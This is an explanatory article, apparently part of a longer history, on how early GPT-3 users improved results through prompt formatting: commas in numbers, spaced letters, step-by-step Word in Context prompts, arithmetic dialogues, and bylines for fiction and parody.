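People often put commas in large numbers, particularly in accounts and reports where the figures add up to a total. Commas might therefore work like the colon prompt, by making the text resemble documents in which a correct answer comes next. If so, how the tokenizer splits the digits would matter much less.

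The gain from Brockman's dollar signs is compatible with both explanations. A dollar sign makes a number look like part of a bill, but it also changes the tokens. GPT-3 has separate tokens for a number with a space in front and for the same digits without one, and the dollar sign takes the place of the space.

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) tested number formats in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* by fine-tuning T5, a Google language model, on addition. In the main experiment, they used a 220-million-parameter version and 1,000 training examples, and changed only how they wrote the numbers.

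| Format | How it shows 832 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 832 | Zero from five digits upwards |
| Spaces | 8 3 2 | Much better on short numbers, zero at 15 digits |
| Words | eight hundred thirty-two | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits, failure from 20 |
| Powers of ten | 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |

The last format did best even though hardly anyone writes numbers that way, so familiarity can't explain its success. Nogueira and colleagues attributed the success to the marker next to each digit, which lets the model identify the digit's place without counting the digits after it. They thought plain digits failed because a token sometimes stands for one digit and sometimes for two.

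This supports the tokenizer explanation but doesn't prove it for GPT-3. T5 could learn a strange format during fine-tuning, whereas an API user had to choose one that GPT-3 could already use. The experiment also didn't test a format with commas. Given enough training examples, every format reached at least 97% accuracy, so an awkward format makes addition harder to learn but not impossible.

Singh and Strouse tested the rival explanation directly, on GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model with a different tokenizer. This tokenizer has a token for every string of one, two or three digits and cuts a long number into threes *from the left*. A comma makes it count from the right:

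```
8302080    →  830 | 208 | 0
8,302,080  →  8 | , | 302 | , | 080
```

The experiment used 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, with eight solved examples in each prompt. GPT-3.5 got 75.6% right with plain digits and 97.8% with commas. Accuracy stayed about as high when the commas were replaced with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs, as in 8#302#080 for 8,302,080, although sums in that form must be very rare.

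Commas also make a text longer, which gives the model more computation before it finishes its answer. To check whether the extra computation was the cause, Singh and Strouse put separators between the groups of digits that the tokenizer already made from the left. This added as many tokens as the commas did but did not recover the lost accuracy, and often made the results worse.

The mistakes in plain digits followed a regular pattern. In a larger set of problems, GPT-3.5 did about as well without commas as with them when the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added. When a final carry made the answer longer than both numbers, accuracy without commas fell to 8.25%. Those wrong answers almost always had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. An extra digit at the front shifts every later token boundary, so the groups of digits in the answer no longer cover the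 same columns as those in the question.

For GPT-3.5, where the tokenizer split a number mattered far more than whether the separator was a comma. Commas probably helped GPT-3 for a similar reason, since its tokenizer split numbers even less regularly. But Singh and Strouse did not test davinci, and a base model may depend more on familiar text than a model trained to answer requests. Trying 8#302#080 on davinci would have tested this.

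Brockman doubted that tokens were the whole problem. People add from right to left so that they can carry, but GPT-3 writes the leftmost digit of the answer first and has to anticipate any carry. Commas don't change that order. If GPT-3 did get over 90% of four-digit sums right with commas, anticipating carries cannot have caused most of its failures without them, though it could still explain many of the remaining errors.

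Cutting a sum into smaller pieces doesn't always help, either. In a test described in MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, with 100 pairs of numbers at each length, a prompt that set out the reasoning steps did not improve GPT-3's results. One suggested explanation is that the model had memorized the usual layout, with no separators between digits. Other users had more success when they had GPT-3 work through a problem in a dialogue.

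### Spaces between letters

Users put a space between every letter of a word so that each letter gets its own token. This is most useful when the task is to rearrange letters. OpenAI's anagram "opoepnnt" and its solution "opponent" may have no tokens in common, but "o p o e p n n t" and "o p p o n e n t" contain the same eight tokens in a different order.

Users reported that GPT-3 solved anagrams considerably better this way. Acrostics, in which the first letters of the lines spell a word, failed with ordinary spelling but worked when the user wrote the relevant letters separately.

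Spacing also helped with letter analogies of the kind that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has long used to study reasoning. In a typical puzzle, the solver is told that "abc" becomes "abd" and must work out what "ijk" should become. GPT-3 solved one such analogy only when the letters were separated by spaces. Even with spaces, it did not solve every analogy.

These reports are weaker evidence than Brockman's tests because they give examples of success but no count of successes and failures. But familiarity is a less likely explanation here than it is for commas, because people rarely write words with spaces between the letters.

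OpenAI's scrambled-word tests may show some of the same effect. With examples, GPT-3 recovered 67.2% of the words that had symbols inserted between their letters, but at most 39.7% on the four tasks that left the letters joined. However, the task with inserted symbols was also easier because it kept the letters in the right order.

Putting spaces between letters uses about three times as much of the context window as ordinary spelling, so fewer solved examples fit into the prompt.

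### The failure to get rhyme

Users did not have similar success with rhyme. GPT-3 could explain what a rhyme was, and its verse seemed to attempt rhymes, but the line endings often didn't sound alike. It managed common pairs that it had probably memorized, but usually failed when users asked for unusual rhymes or specified the words.

Many users tried to get GPT-3 to rhyme, some hoping to show that the tokenizer wasn't to blame. They put spaces between letters, added notes on pronunciation, and wrote the rhyming words in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which has a symbol for each speech sound, at the beginnings or ends of lines. GPT-3 could give the phonetic spelling of a surprising number of English words, but none of these formats made it rhyme fluently.

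Tokenization could explain why methods that had worked for arithmetic didn't work for rhyme. Adding a comma to a number splits it into tokens that appear often in GPT-3's training text about quantities. Rhyme depends on sound, and a token doesn't directly show how a word sounds or even how it is spelled. The model has to learn from poems and songs which tokens rhyme, almost pair by pair. Reformatting the prompt can't supply that knowledge unless the user also supplies the rhymes.

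The explanation is reasonable, and it fits with how Lau and colleagues trained their sonnet-writing model, which was on the individual letters of rhyming words. But the failed prompts are poor evidence for it. Phonetic spelling is rare in ordinary text, so GPT-3 may have learned the symbols without being able to use them while writing a poem. It is also hard to say how many failed prompts are enough to show that a model lacks an ability.

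### Digits in later models

Developers have largely abandoned the irregular number tokens that GPT-3 used. According to Singh and Strouse, Google's PaLM, Meta's first two Llama models and Mistral's model all gave each digit its own token, while OpenAI used tokens of up to three digits for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Adding commas to numbers still raised the accuracy of the first GPT-4 version they tested from 84.4% to 98.9%. The effect was weaker in an update three months later and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which they presumed to be a smaller model.

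Both ways of splitting numbers were still in use in 2025. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, and gives strong evidence that Claude Opus 4.1 does much the same. Google's Gemma 3 uses single digits, and Gemini 2.5 appears to do so too. The researchers asked each model to add two random numbers of equal length and write only the answer, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew for every model that did not run code.

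GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. At those lengths, splitting the digits into threes from the left gives the same groups as splitting them from the right, so adding commas would not change the groups. Its lower accuracy at other lengths suggests that commas might still help there. Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts and found none that did significantly better, but they do not report whether any of them used commas.

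Single-digit tokens haven't solved the problem. The models that use them lined up the columns wrongly *more* often overall than those that use groups of three. Many other errors involved a carry, as Brockman had suspected for GPT-3. A model would carry a 1 from a column that added up to 9, or fail to carry from one that added up to 10. Bie and colleagues found that these errors often behaved like independent accidents. If a sum has n such columns and the model gets each one wrong with probability p, then

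P(no carry error) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model had a 2% chance of making a carry error in each of 15 columns, it would avoid all carry errors only about 74% of the time. Splitting the numbers into tokens differently would not obviously change that.

Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro run code made far more difference. It usually wrote a short Python program, and its accuracy stayed high even on very long numbers. It still sometimes made mistakes because it didn't use the program or copied the result wrongly.

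## Splitting a task into steps: Word in Context and arithmetic dialogues

Users got better answers from GPT-3 by having it work through a problem in small written steps, each of which became part of the prompt for the next. The best-documented case is Word in Context (WiC), a test on which GPT-3 had done no better than chance with OpenAI's prompts.

### OpenAI's score on Word in Context

Each WiC item has two sentences that share a word, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same sense in both. For example, "board" has different senses in "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows". The development set has 638 items, split evenly between yes and no answers, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

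In its prompt, OpenAI gave GPT-3 the two sentences and asked whether the word was "used in the same way" in both. With 32 solved examples, GPT-3 scored 49.4% on the test set. Brown and colleagues tried "a number of different phrasings and formulations", but none worked well. They suspected that GPT-3 had trouble with any task that involved comparing two pieces of text, because it had also done fairly badly at judging whether one sentence implies another.

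A larger model did only slightly better with the same kind of question. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a model that has three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and scored 58.5% few-shot. The paper lists GPT-3's few-shot score as 55.3%, which differs from the published test score and is almost certainly its result on the development set.

The paper also lists a zero-shot score of 0% for GPT-3. A model that couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones would get some items right by chance, so the zero probably means the scoring didn't recognize GPT-3's output as an answer.

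### Defining the word before comparing

Matt Brockman, who had tested commas in sums, tried WiC on davinci at the start of August 2020. He had the model write a short definition of the word in each sentence and then compare the definitions rather than the sentences. This took three separate API calls per item.

1. The first call contained one of the sentences, in this layout:

```
Tom said '[sentence]' I asked Tom what '[word]'
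specifically means in this context, he clarified it is another word for
```

2. The second call did the same for the other sentence, with the first sentence and its definition still in the prompt. Brockman hoped that the model would repeat the definition if the sense was the same and write a new one if it wasn't. He also set a small penalty on repeated tokens, to make a new definition slightly more likely.

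3. The third call contained the two definitions, but neither the sentences nor the word itself:

```
Tom says that this means [definition 1]; Jerry says this means [definition 2]
Q: Are Tom and Jerry basically saying the same thing here? A:
```

Brockman put ten finished definitions in front of the first two prompts and eight solved comparisons in front of the third, with separate sets for nouns and verbs. The examples all came from WiC's training set, but Davinci had written the definitions, and some were poor. For instance, it had defined "to classify" as another word for "to classify". Brockman had marked a few as bad, but he kept all ten in the final version. The only answers he took from the dataset were the yes or no at the end of each comparison.

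One item he tried the method on used "play" in two sentences, one about a speech that didn't play well with the American public and the other "Play football". In the first sentence, davinci defined the word as "perform" or "to act", and in the second as "compete" or "to engage in a contest". In the third call, it correctly answered that Tom and Jerry were not saying the same thing.

The method failed on "end", which appeared in a sentence about an experiment that came to an inglorious end and in "The end was exciting". Davinci defined both as "conclusion" and so answered yes, but the dataset counts them as different senses. The third call could not correct this because its prompt no longer included the sentences. In another item, one sentence described actors trying to give life to a heavy play, and the other described a milk carton with a life of thousands of years. Davinci defined "life"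 as "success" in the first and "existence" in the second. It correctly answered no even though "success" is a bad definition, so a correct answer does not show that the steps were correct.

Over the whole development set, davinci got 442 of the 638 items right.

| Items | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 638 | 442 | 69.3% |
| Nouns | 395 | 283 | 71.6% |
| Verbs | 243 | 159 | 65.4% |
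| Same sense | 319 | 227 | 71.2% |
| Different sense | 319 | 215 | 67.4% |

With this many items, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.693 × 0.307 / 638) ≈ 0.036

or about 3.6 points either way. Luck can't explain the difference between 69.3% and guessing, and it is a very unlikely explanation for the 14-point gain over OpenAI's 55.3% on the same items.

Fine-tuned BERT-Large had scored 69.6%, almost the same as Brockman's method, but on the test set rather than the development set. GPT-3's few-shot score was about six points lower on the test set, so the score for Brockman's method might have been lower there too. The best fine-tuned system in OpenAI's comparison scored 76.1%.

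Brockman may also have tuned his prompts on the items he used for scoring. Notes in his code list an overall accuracy of 67.2%, with 59% on the same-sense items and 74% on the others. These figures don't match the results the code computed and were probably left over from an earlier version. If so, the final figure is slightly too high, though an accuracy of 67.2% would have supported the same conclusion.

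The method also used much more computation than OpenAI's. Checking the development set took more than 1,900 calls, and each definition was several tokens long. The comparison with OpenAI's score is therefore unequal, but that matters less to whether davinci could do the task at all.

The result counts against the idea that GPT-3 was generally unable to compare two pieces of text, since Brockman's third call was a comparison, though two short lists of synonyms are easier to compare than two sentences. It seems that davinci could usually explain a word in context and tell whether two explanations agreed, but that OpenAI's question did not get it to combine these abilities. Brockman didn't run OpenAI's question through his own setup, so the effect of the steps can't be separated from the effects of the new wording, the separate examples for nouns and verbs, and the penalty on repetition.

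### The 2023 rerun

Brockman returned to WiC in February 2023, while working for OthersideAI, which makes the writing assistant HyperWrite. *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do...* (Brockman, 2023) reports tests of the original davinci and three later versions, again on the development set. This time he used a single call for each item. The prompt contained ten solved examples, each with two sentences, the word's meaning in each, and a verdict. The model then wrote the two meanings and the verdict for a new item.

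He tried three layouts: plain text, JSON (a standard format for structured data) and calls to an imaginary computer function. He also tried the function layout without examples. OthersideAI's *Re-Running Word in Context* (2023) adds results for some newer models, including GPT-4.

| Model | Plain text, 10 examples | JSON, 10 examples | Code, 10 examples | Code, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
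| davinci (original) | 60% | 57% | 55% | 47% |
| text-davinci-001 | 61% | 58% | 52% | 52% |
| text-davinci-002 | 39% | 63% | 65% | 55% |
| text-davinci-003 | 68% | 69% | 67% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 75% | 75% | 73% |

The title of Brockman's article slightly overstates how well the original model did. The model's best score, 60%, is clearly better than guessing but nine points below his 2020 result. It is less than five points above the 55.3% from OpenAI's direct question, a difference that could be due to chance. Having davinci write out the meanings in a single completion therefore did not reliably improve on asking directly.

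Brockman didn't investigate why the older method did so much better. Making the comparison in a separate call may have helped by keeping the sentences from interfering with it. The prompts and their examples were also worded differently, and OpenAI could have changed the model behind the API in the meantime.

One of the 2023 examples was also mislabeled in two of the layouts. In the dataset, "admit" has different senses in "The French doors admit onto the yard" and "He admitted his errors". The plain-text prompt labels the two uses dissimilar, but the JSON and code prompts, as Brockman printed them, label them similar. This may have lowered davinci's scores in those layouts by a few points. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap with 2020, because the plain-text prompt had the correct label and still reached only 60%. Min and colleagues also found that wrong labels in examples often do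 little harm.

Some of the lowest scores probably reflect trouble with the format. Guessing on every item would almost never produce a score as low as the 39% that text-davinci-002 got in plain text. OthersideAI called the result weird and did not explain it. Davinci's 47% without examples is within the range expected from guessing. OthersideAI did not try the other zero-shot prompts on davinci, because "things started breaking" and they didn't seem to help the model.

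On the newer models, Brockman also tested whether the written meanings were still necessary. One zero-shot prompt had the model write them out, another described a function that worked out the two senses but returned only the verdict, and a third did not mention senses at all. With these prompts, text-davinci-003 scored 61%, 60% and 59%, and GPT-4 scored 73%, 72% and 72%. Brockman saw a hint in the text-davinci-003 results that describing the step without writing it out could help. But one percentage point is only about six items, so these tests show no clear benefit from either describing the step or writing it out. He also warned that the later models might have been trained on the development set, which could have raised their scores with any prompt.

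### Why written steps can help

GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token: one pass through its network. When it has to answer OpenAI's question with an immediate yes or no, it must work out the word's sense in both sentences and compare them in a single pass. If it writes definitions first, it gets a new pass for every token, and each pass can use everything already written.

Reynolds and McDonell compared this to giving a student scratch paper. They thought it might partly explain why GPT-3 seemed to understand so much in open-ended writing but scored close to chance on some sections of a large multiple-choice exam by Hendrycks and colleagues. They did not rerun the exam to check.

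In Brockman's 2020 method, with s₁ and s₂ for the sentences and d₁ and d₂ for the definitions, the model produced

- d₁ from P(definition | s₁)
- d₂ from P(definition | s₁, d₁, s₂)
- the verdict from P(yes or no | d₁, d₂)

These steps are all fairly ordinary things to write. People often explain a word with a synonym or say whether two explanations mean the same thing, but they seldom write two unrelated sentences and then ask whether a word means the same in both. So the steps might also have worked for the same reason as the colon prompt for translation, by making each wanted continuation more natural. Brockman's results don't distinguish between this explanation and the extra computation.

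If splitting a task into steps helps because it gives GPT-3 more computation, the answer has to come last. GPT-3 can't change a token it has already written, so an explanation that follows the answer can only justify it. Reynolds and McDonell therefore recommended phrases that delay the answer, such as "Let's consider each of these answer choices".

Putting off the verdict creates a practical problem for anyone scoring thousands of answers. The reasoning can be any length, and the model may wander off without ever giving an answer. Reynolds and McDonell's solution was to calculate, after each new token,

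P("Thus, the correct answer is" | text so far)

They added the phrase to the text where this probability peaked, and the model then had to finish the sentence. A program can detect a peak only after passing it, so it must generate some extra text and then discard it. Brockman avoided the problem by limiting each call to one short answer.

### Arithmetic in dialogue

AI Dungeon players were getting GPT-3 to work in steps before Brockman's test. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, an index kept by the writer Gwern Branwen, lists several anonymous 4chan message board posts from 2020. In some, players talked to Holo, a "wise wolf" character. In others, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo* did arithmetic. On 17 July 2020 the Twitter user KaryoKleptid posted similar dialogues, in which, according to Reynolds and McDonell, GPT-3 was made to break mathematical problems into steps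 and find answers by brute force.

Brute force here means testing possible answers one after another. Suppose the task is to find a positive whole number that gives 42 when added to its own square. A character in the dialogue could try 1, which gives 2, then 2, which gives 6, and so on up to 6, which gives 42. Each check is a small sum that GPT-3 could usually do. To answer directly, it would have to do much more work before producing the first token of the answer.

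In 2017, Ling and colleagues published work on models that learned to solve algebra problems by generating a written rationale. The 4chan players later discovered that they could get useful steps from GPT-3 with a prompt alone. The headline of a 2026 article by Reisner, "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning", is too strong if it means that nobody had tried written steps before.

The most detailed record of such a dialogue is by Robertson (2020), in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, who got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers in AI Dungeon. The method relies on recursion, which means solving a problem by reducing it to a smaller version of itself:

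sum(9, 3, 4, 5) = 9 + sum(3, 4, 5)

Robertson first had GPT-3 explain how to do this, with mixed success. It agreed that the procedure should start by taking an item from an empty list, but when Robertson asked how that would work, it replied that it wouldn't and that the program would crash. Later it suggested cutting the list into halves or into three parts. Robertson steered it back to removing one item at a time, so a good deal of the final plan was Robertson's.

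For the calculation, Robertson used two copies of the game. In one, GPT-3 picked out the first item and wrote down the rest of the list. In the other, it added that item to a running total. Robertson copied the results between them.

| List | Total so far | First item | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| 4, 5 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 5 | 21 |

The answer is right. Twice during the run, GPT-3 gave no answer and Robertson generated a new completion. Every addition was small, and GPT-3 had been nearly perfect on sums of this size in OpenAI's tests.

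GPT-3 had more trouble with larger numbers. When asked for 455 plus 38, it answered 483 and wrote, "I remembered to carry this time!" Robertson told it that the answer was 493. It then correctly answered 278 plus 56 and 245 plus 76, which both require carrying. For 115 plus 23, which doesn't, it carried a 1 and got 1241 instead of 138. Robertson concluded that the model had almost learned to carry and had then overdone it. These few sums are not enough to show whether it had learned anything from the correction.

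Robertson thought that "anyone (patient) with an hour to burn" could reproduce the results, but some readers couldn't. One pasted the opening question into AI Dungeon and got a quite different answer, and the replies became more confused as the game went on. Robertson advised continuing the conversation instead of giving up after one response, though an exact match would require a copy of the original game.

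Another reader warned that the most widely shared examples would be those where the human's share of the work was hardest to see. The concern is fair here, because Robertson chose the method, corrected mistakes, moved information between the two games and decided when an answer didn't count. The run still shows that GPT-3 could carry out the separate steps, but it is much weaker evidence that GPT-3 could organize them by itself.

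Choosing among completions is another form of human help that can go unnoticed. One commenter on Robertson's post recommended starting with about four solved examples, then asking a new question and generating completions until one was good. After about three rounds of this, the prompt worked much better than one written entirely by hand. But the person has to recognize a good answer, so the success rate during those rounds is a poor measure of what the model can do unaided. The fair measure is how often it answers later questions correctly on the first attempt.

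Other users also split tasks outside arithmetic into steps. An AI Dungeon player who wanted code to turn words into Pig Latin had GPT-3 suggest five strategies and choose the most plausible. The player then told GPT-3 it had made mistakes, asked it to list what they might be, and let it try again. The code did not always work, but the player found it much better than code written in one attempt. The player also had one character write while another criticized each line, because a single character tended to stay consistent with its own earlier mistakes. These methods did not get GPT-3 to rhyme, and the player gave no success rates for the tasks where they helped.

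### Seed phrases and templates

A person had to guide every step of the dialogues, which made them impractical for a benchmark with thousands of questions. Reynolds and McDonell wanted to replace the person with a standard piece of text that would fit around any question. They called this text a metaprompt because GPT-3 itself would write the task-specific part of the prompt.

The shortest metaprompts were seed phrases placed after the question, such as "This problem asks us to" or "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps". These phrases contain no information about the problem. Reynolds and McDonell expected them to work because GPT-3 had been trained on many worked solutions, so a prompt only had to indicate that one should come next. This extended their idea of task location from tasks to methods of solving them.

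Their mathematical example doesn't support this very well. The problem defined f(x) = x*x and asked for f(f(3)). After the seed about splitting the problem into steps, davinci at temperature 0 wrote:

```
f(f(3)) = f(3*3) = 3*3*3 = 27
```

The correct answer is 81, because f(3) is 9 and f(9) is 9 times 9. Davinci substituted 3*3 for only one of the two x's. In its next sentence it correctly worked out that f(3) was 9, but still answered 27. The extra reasoning repeated the wrong result already in the text, as Reynolds and McDonell warned could happen after a premature verdict. Their caption does not mention the error.

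They also tried an analogy question from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The task was to find the pair of words related in the same way as "braggart" and "modesty". The best option is "fledgling" and "experience", since a braggart lacks modesty and a fledgling lacks experience. With the same seed, davinci wrote a sensible four-step plan that included identifying the relationship and eliminating options that didn't fit. The printed sample ends before davinci applies the plan.

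To keep the model from drifting, Reynolds and McDonell also used fill-in-the-blank templates, in which fixed text alternates with short completions. The template for the analogy began with a statement that each option would be analysed, followed by the first option. Davinci produced accurate definitions of "fledgling" and "experience" but no explanation of how they were related, and the sample ends there. A template like this controls the order of the work, as Brockman's three calls did, but his calls also fixed what each step had to produce, which made it easier to get a verdict at the end.

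One of these three samples has a wrong answer, and the other two have no answer. They show that a generic phrase could make davinci write in steps, but not that the steps made its answers more accurate. Brown and colleagues had provided a baseline for the analogies, reporting 53.7% accuracy zero-shot and 65.2% few-shot on 374 of them. Reynolds and McDonell left the comparison with that baseline to future work. In 2022, the chain-of-thought papers by Wei and colleagues and by Kojima and colleagues tested the general approach on a larger scale.

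## Fiction, parody and borrowed voices

OpenAI tested GPT-3 mostly on tasks with right answers. Its main test of open-ended writing was an experiment in which readers could barely tell short news articles by GPT-3 from human ones. API users had the model write stories, parodies, poems and imaginary interviews, and some found these more impressive than its benchmark scores. Users chose which completions to publish, so their claims need more checking than arithmetic scores do.

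### The news test and four poems

OpenAI's researchers had GPT-3 write an article of about 200 words for each of 25 titles and subtitles from newser.com. About 80 people per model then read a mixture of human and generated articles and rated how likely each was to be machine-written. People who read articles from a deliberately bad model judged correctly 86% of the time, which suggests that participants were making an effort. Accuracy was 76% for the smallest version of GPT-3 and 52% for the largest. It was also 52% in a smaller experiment with articles of about 500 words.

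For this test, the researchers generated five articles for each title, and a program chose the one closest in length to the human version, so nobody picked out the best. But participants judged only who had written each article, and a dull one could pass as human as easily as a good one. They were also told not to look anything up, which left them little chance of catching invented facts.

No benchmark in OpenAI's paper scored stories, parodies or poems written by GPT-3. StoryCloze, a test about short stories, only required the model to choose the right ending. The paper's appendix prints four poems in the style of Wallace Stevens. The researchers generated them after trying a few prompts and published them without selecting among them. Their prompt contained poems by C. P. Cavafy and John Ashbery, each with its title and author, followed by the title "Shadows on the Way" and Stevens's name.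 API users came to rely on the same technique.

### Titles, bylines and names

In most documents, a title and an author's name come just before the work, so a base model tends to continue them with something that fits both. The blogger Arram Sabeti began one story with the line "Here's a short story by Terry Pratchett", followed by a title and a byline. Gwern Branwen, who posted a large collection of GPT-3 fiction and verse in 2020, typed "A new essay by Gwern Branwen" and got a close imitation of Branwen's own essays. Branwen had expected to need fine-tuning for this.

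A name can specify many traits at once, including some the user didn't have in mind. In *The Generative Age*, an essay on AI entertainment, Sabeti wrote that GPT-3 was already good at impersonating people. Sabeti also posted an imaginary interview with Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, keeping the best of GPT-3's answers. In the interview, the emperor gives sensible Stoic advice about what is and isn't in our power. He also repeats a famous argument about death from Epicurus, the founder of a rival school, praises Moleskine notebooks and recommends a modern self-help book. GPT-3 had probably learned more from the many later texts that quote the emperor than from his own writing.

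The kind of text a prompt indicates can matter as much as the name. A fiction writer who signs as CJW gave GPT-3 some lines by the rock band The Mars Volta and found that it got stuck in the repetition typical of song lyrics. When CJW introduced the singer as a "great poet", the results were more promising, though the completion soon turned into an essay about the poem.

Spelling and grammar are also evidence about the supposed author. Branwen advised users to avoid mistakes in their prompts because a base model will continue careless writing with more careless writing.

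For fiction, Branwen set the temperature high, sometimes at 1, because the most predictable continuation of a story is rarely the most interesting. For verse, Branwen's best method was to generate the first few lines as single completions at high temperature. Once the poem had several distinctive lines, Branwen switched to the "best of" setting, with about five completions at a time.

### Harry Potter by Ernest Hemingway

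Writing a prompt could take a lot of work. After the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether software could rewrite *Harry Potter* in Hemingway's voice, Branwen tried several ways of getting GPT-3 to write such parodies.

1. Branwen supplied a plot summary from Wikipedia and asked for a summary in Hemingway's style. GPT-3 copied the original word for word, announced a "much shorter and boring version", copied it again and added "Just kidding."
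2. Branwen took out the Wikipedia text and described the style in more detail, as "terse, manly, hardboiled". GPT-3 responded with one-line reviews of famous books, most of them obscene.
3. A prompt that asked what would happen if Hemingway had written the novel produced a list of chapter titles, including "Hogwarts School of Potions".
4. Branwen then wrote a heading that announced parodies by various famous authors, added Hemingway's byline and wrote the first few sentences of his parody, starting with "It was a cold day on Privet Drive."

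With the fourth prompt, GPT-3 finished the Hemingway parody and then parodied other authors, each under a new byline. In its Jane Austen version, "a broken Harry is in want of a book". In its P. G. Wodehouse version, the headmaster turns his lorgnette "precisely three-quarters of a millimeter to port".

The earlier prompts were clear to a human reader, but a request to summarize a novel in a silly style could come from a joke thread or a page of reviews, and GPT-3 continued it as if it did. Starting the parody in the prompt leaves fewer plausible continuations. The colon prompt for translation worked similarly, by making anything other than a translation unlikely. Branwen also changed the heading and layout, so the added sentences may not account for all of the improvement.

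Writing the opening also had a drawback. In a later run, the prompt contained a longer Hemingway parody, and its content leaked into the parodies that followed. The H. P. Lovecraft version opens on a very cold day in Privet Drive, and Harry "felt nothing at all". In the Franz Kafka version, the day is stormy and Harry doesn't feel the weather. Both use short, flat sentences that sound more like the Hemingway example than like either author. Reynolds and McDonell saw a similar effect in translation, where the content of a single example seemed to affect the next sentence.

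Branwen got a more convincing imitation of Lovecraft from a new prompt that still included the Hemingway example. The prompt described a girl called Jane whose homework was to write the opening scene as Lovecraft would, with words such as "rugose" and "scabrous". GPT-3's version begins with "repellent and overnourished ferns". The added description of Lovecraft's vocabulary probably helped, but it is unclear whether the homework framing did.

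Rewriting a particular passage was harder. Branwen gave GPT-3 a story about an orphan called Jane Morland and tried to get it to retell the same events in the style of J. R. R. Tolkien. Some completions copied nearly every sentence and only changed a clergyman into a wizard, while others told an unrelated story. Occasionally GPT-3 succeeded. In one completion, Jane became Samwise of "Hobbitshire" and kept most of her misfortunes. Branwen took these successes as proof that the model could do the task, but found no wording that worked reliably and did not count how often GPT-3 succeeded.

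Readers could easily lose track of who had written what. Literary Hub printed the start of the Hemingway parody as an opener that GPT-3 had generated, although Branwen had written the first sentences.

### Four ways to introduce a story

The users' most systematic comparison of fiction prompts was Sabeti's, in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*. Every prompt contained the same invented title, "They Come From The Earth", and the same invented author, John Vickersonik. Only the line above them changed. Sabeti ranked the four lines in advance by how good he expected the stories to be:

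- best: "Here is an award winning short story:"
- second: "Here is a short story:"
- third: "I wrote this short story plz enjoy:"
- worst: "Here is a short story from", followed by a source

He generated five story openings with each prompt at a temperature of 0.75 and published all 20. He left out four other completions that were something other than a story, such as a summary or a copyright notice.

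Sabeti reported that the results were what he had expected. In one of the "award winning" stories, a crowd gathers to see a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". In a story from the prompt he ranked last, children find strange things in the ground and "their parents called scientists right away". He also noticed more spelling and grammar mistakes with that prompt.

The direction of the effect is plausible, since published prize-winners contain fewer clumsy sentences than stories by people who write "plz". But the five stories in each group vary a lot. One "plz enjoy" story opens with a fluent paragraph about invaders boring up through the planet's crust, and in one from the last prompt, a hungry hunter with a can of beans hears something squelching towards him. One of the "award winning" stories, about three monsters living under a barn, is no better than either. A reader who didn't know the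 prompts might sort the extremes correctly but struggle with the rest.

Sabeti knew which prompt had produced each story and had already predicted the order. In a stronger test, other people would have rated the stories in shuffled order, and Sabeti would have reported which prompts led to the four discarded completions. If most came from the "award winning" prompt, for instance, that prompt would be less useful than its stories suggest.

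Sabeti published every story he generated, which was rare. Readers can therefore check his judgement and see that the introduction probably changed the style more than the plot.

### Expert voices and correct answers

There is little evidence that attributing an answer to an expert improved GPT-3's output, even if attributing a story to an award-winning author did. In Reynolds and McDonell's translation tests, the prompt about a masterful translator did better than the plain colon prompt on Babbage but not on Curie. The two prompts also differed in layout, so the gain on Babbage may have had little to do with the translator's skill.

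Branwen's Turing-style dialogue shows the limits of describing a character as clever. The prompt introduced an AI assistant as "helpful, creative, clever, good at poem-writing". Commas in the numbers helped GPT-3 with addition, but without them the assistant still gave 71492 as the sum of 34957 and 70764. The correct answer is 105,721.

An expert's name in a prompt can make a careful answer more likely if the model is able to produce one. The name doesn't change how the tokenizer splits digits or provide the extra computation that written steps do. A character who works through a problem aloud, like those in the arithmetic dialogues, may therefore help for reasons unrelated to the character's supposed intelligence.

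### How much users threw away

Branwen measured progress in poetry by how many completions a person had to read to find one worth showing. It took 50 to 100 with the largest GPT-2 model, which Branwen had fine-tuned on poetry, and about five, perhaps as few as three, with GPT-3 and a good prompt. Branwen called this a 20-fold improvement, but these ranges give anything from 10-fold (50 to 5) to about 33-fold (100 to 3).

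Branwen estimated these figures from memory, and he wrote the prompts, chose the poems and set the standard for a good one himself. The GPT-3 figure also applies only "once the prompt is dialed in", so it leaves out the completions he read while improving the prompt, of which there were many for the *Harry Potter* parodies. Still, a 10-fold difference is large enough that some of it is probably real, especially as GPT-3 had no special training on poetry.

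Branwen guessed that the published samples were, on average, roughly the better of two, and warned that they were not strictly scientific. Branwen deleted and regenerated whole passages but did not edit GPT-3's sentences.

Sabeti explained more fully how he selected text for the Pratchett story in *AI Fan Fiction*. He wrote a script that generated twelve continuations, each a few lines long. He picked one, the script added it to the story, and GPT-3 generated twelve more. If he liked none, he asked for another twelve. Near the end he was going through 60 to 120 suggestions for each choice, so he discarded 98 or 99% of what GPT-3 wrote at that stage.

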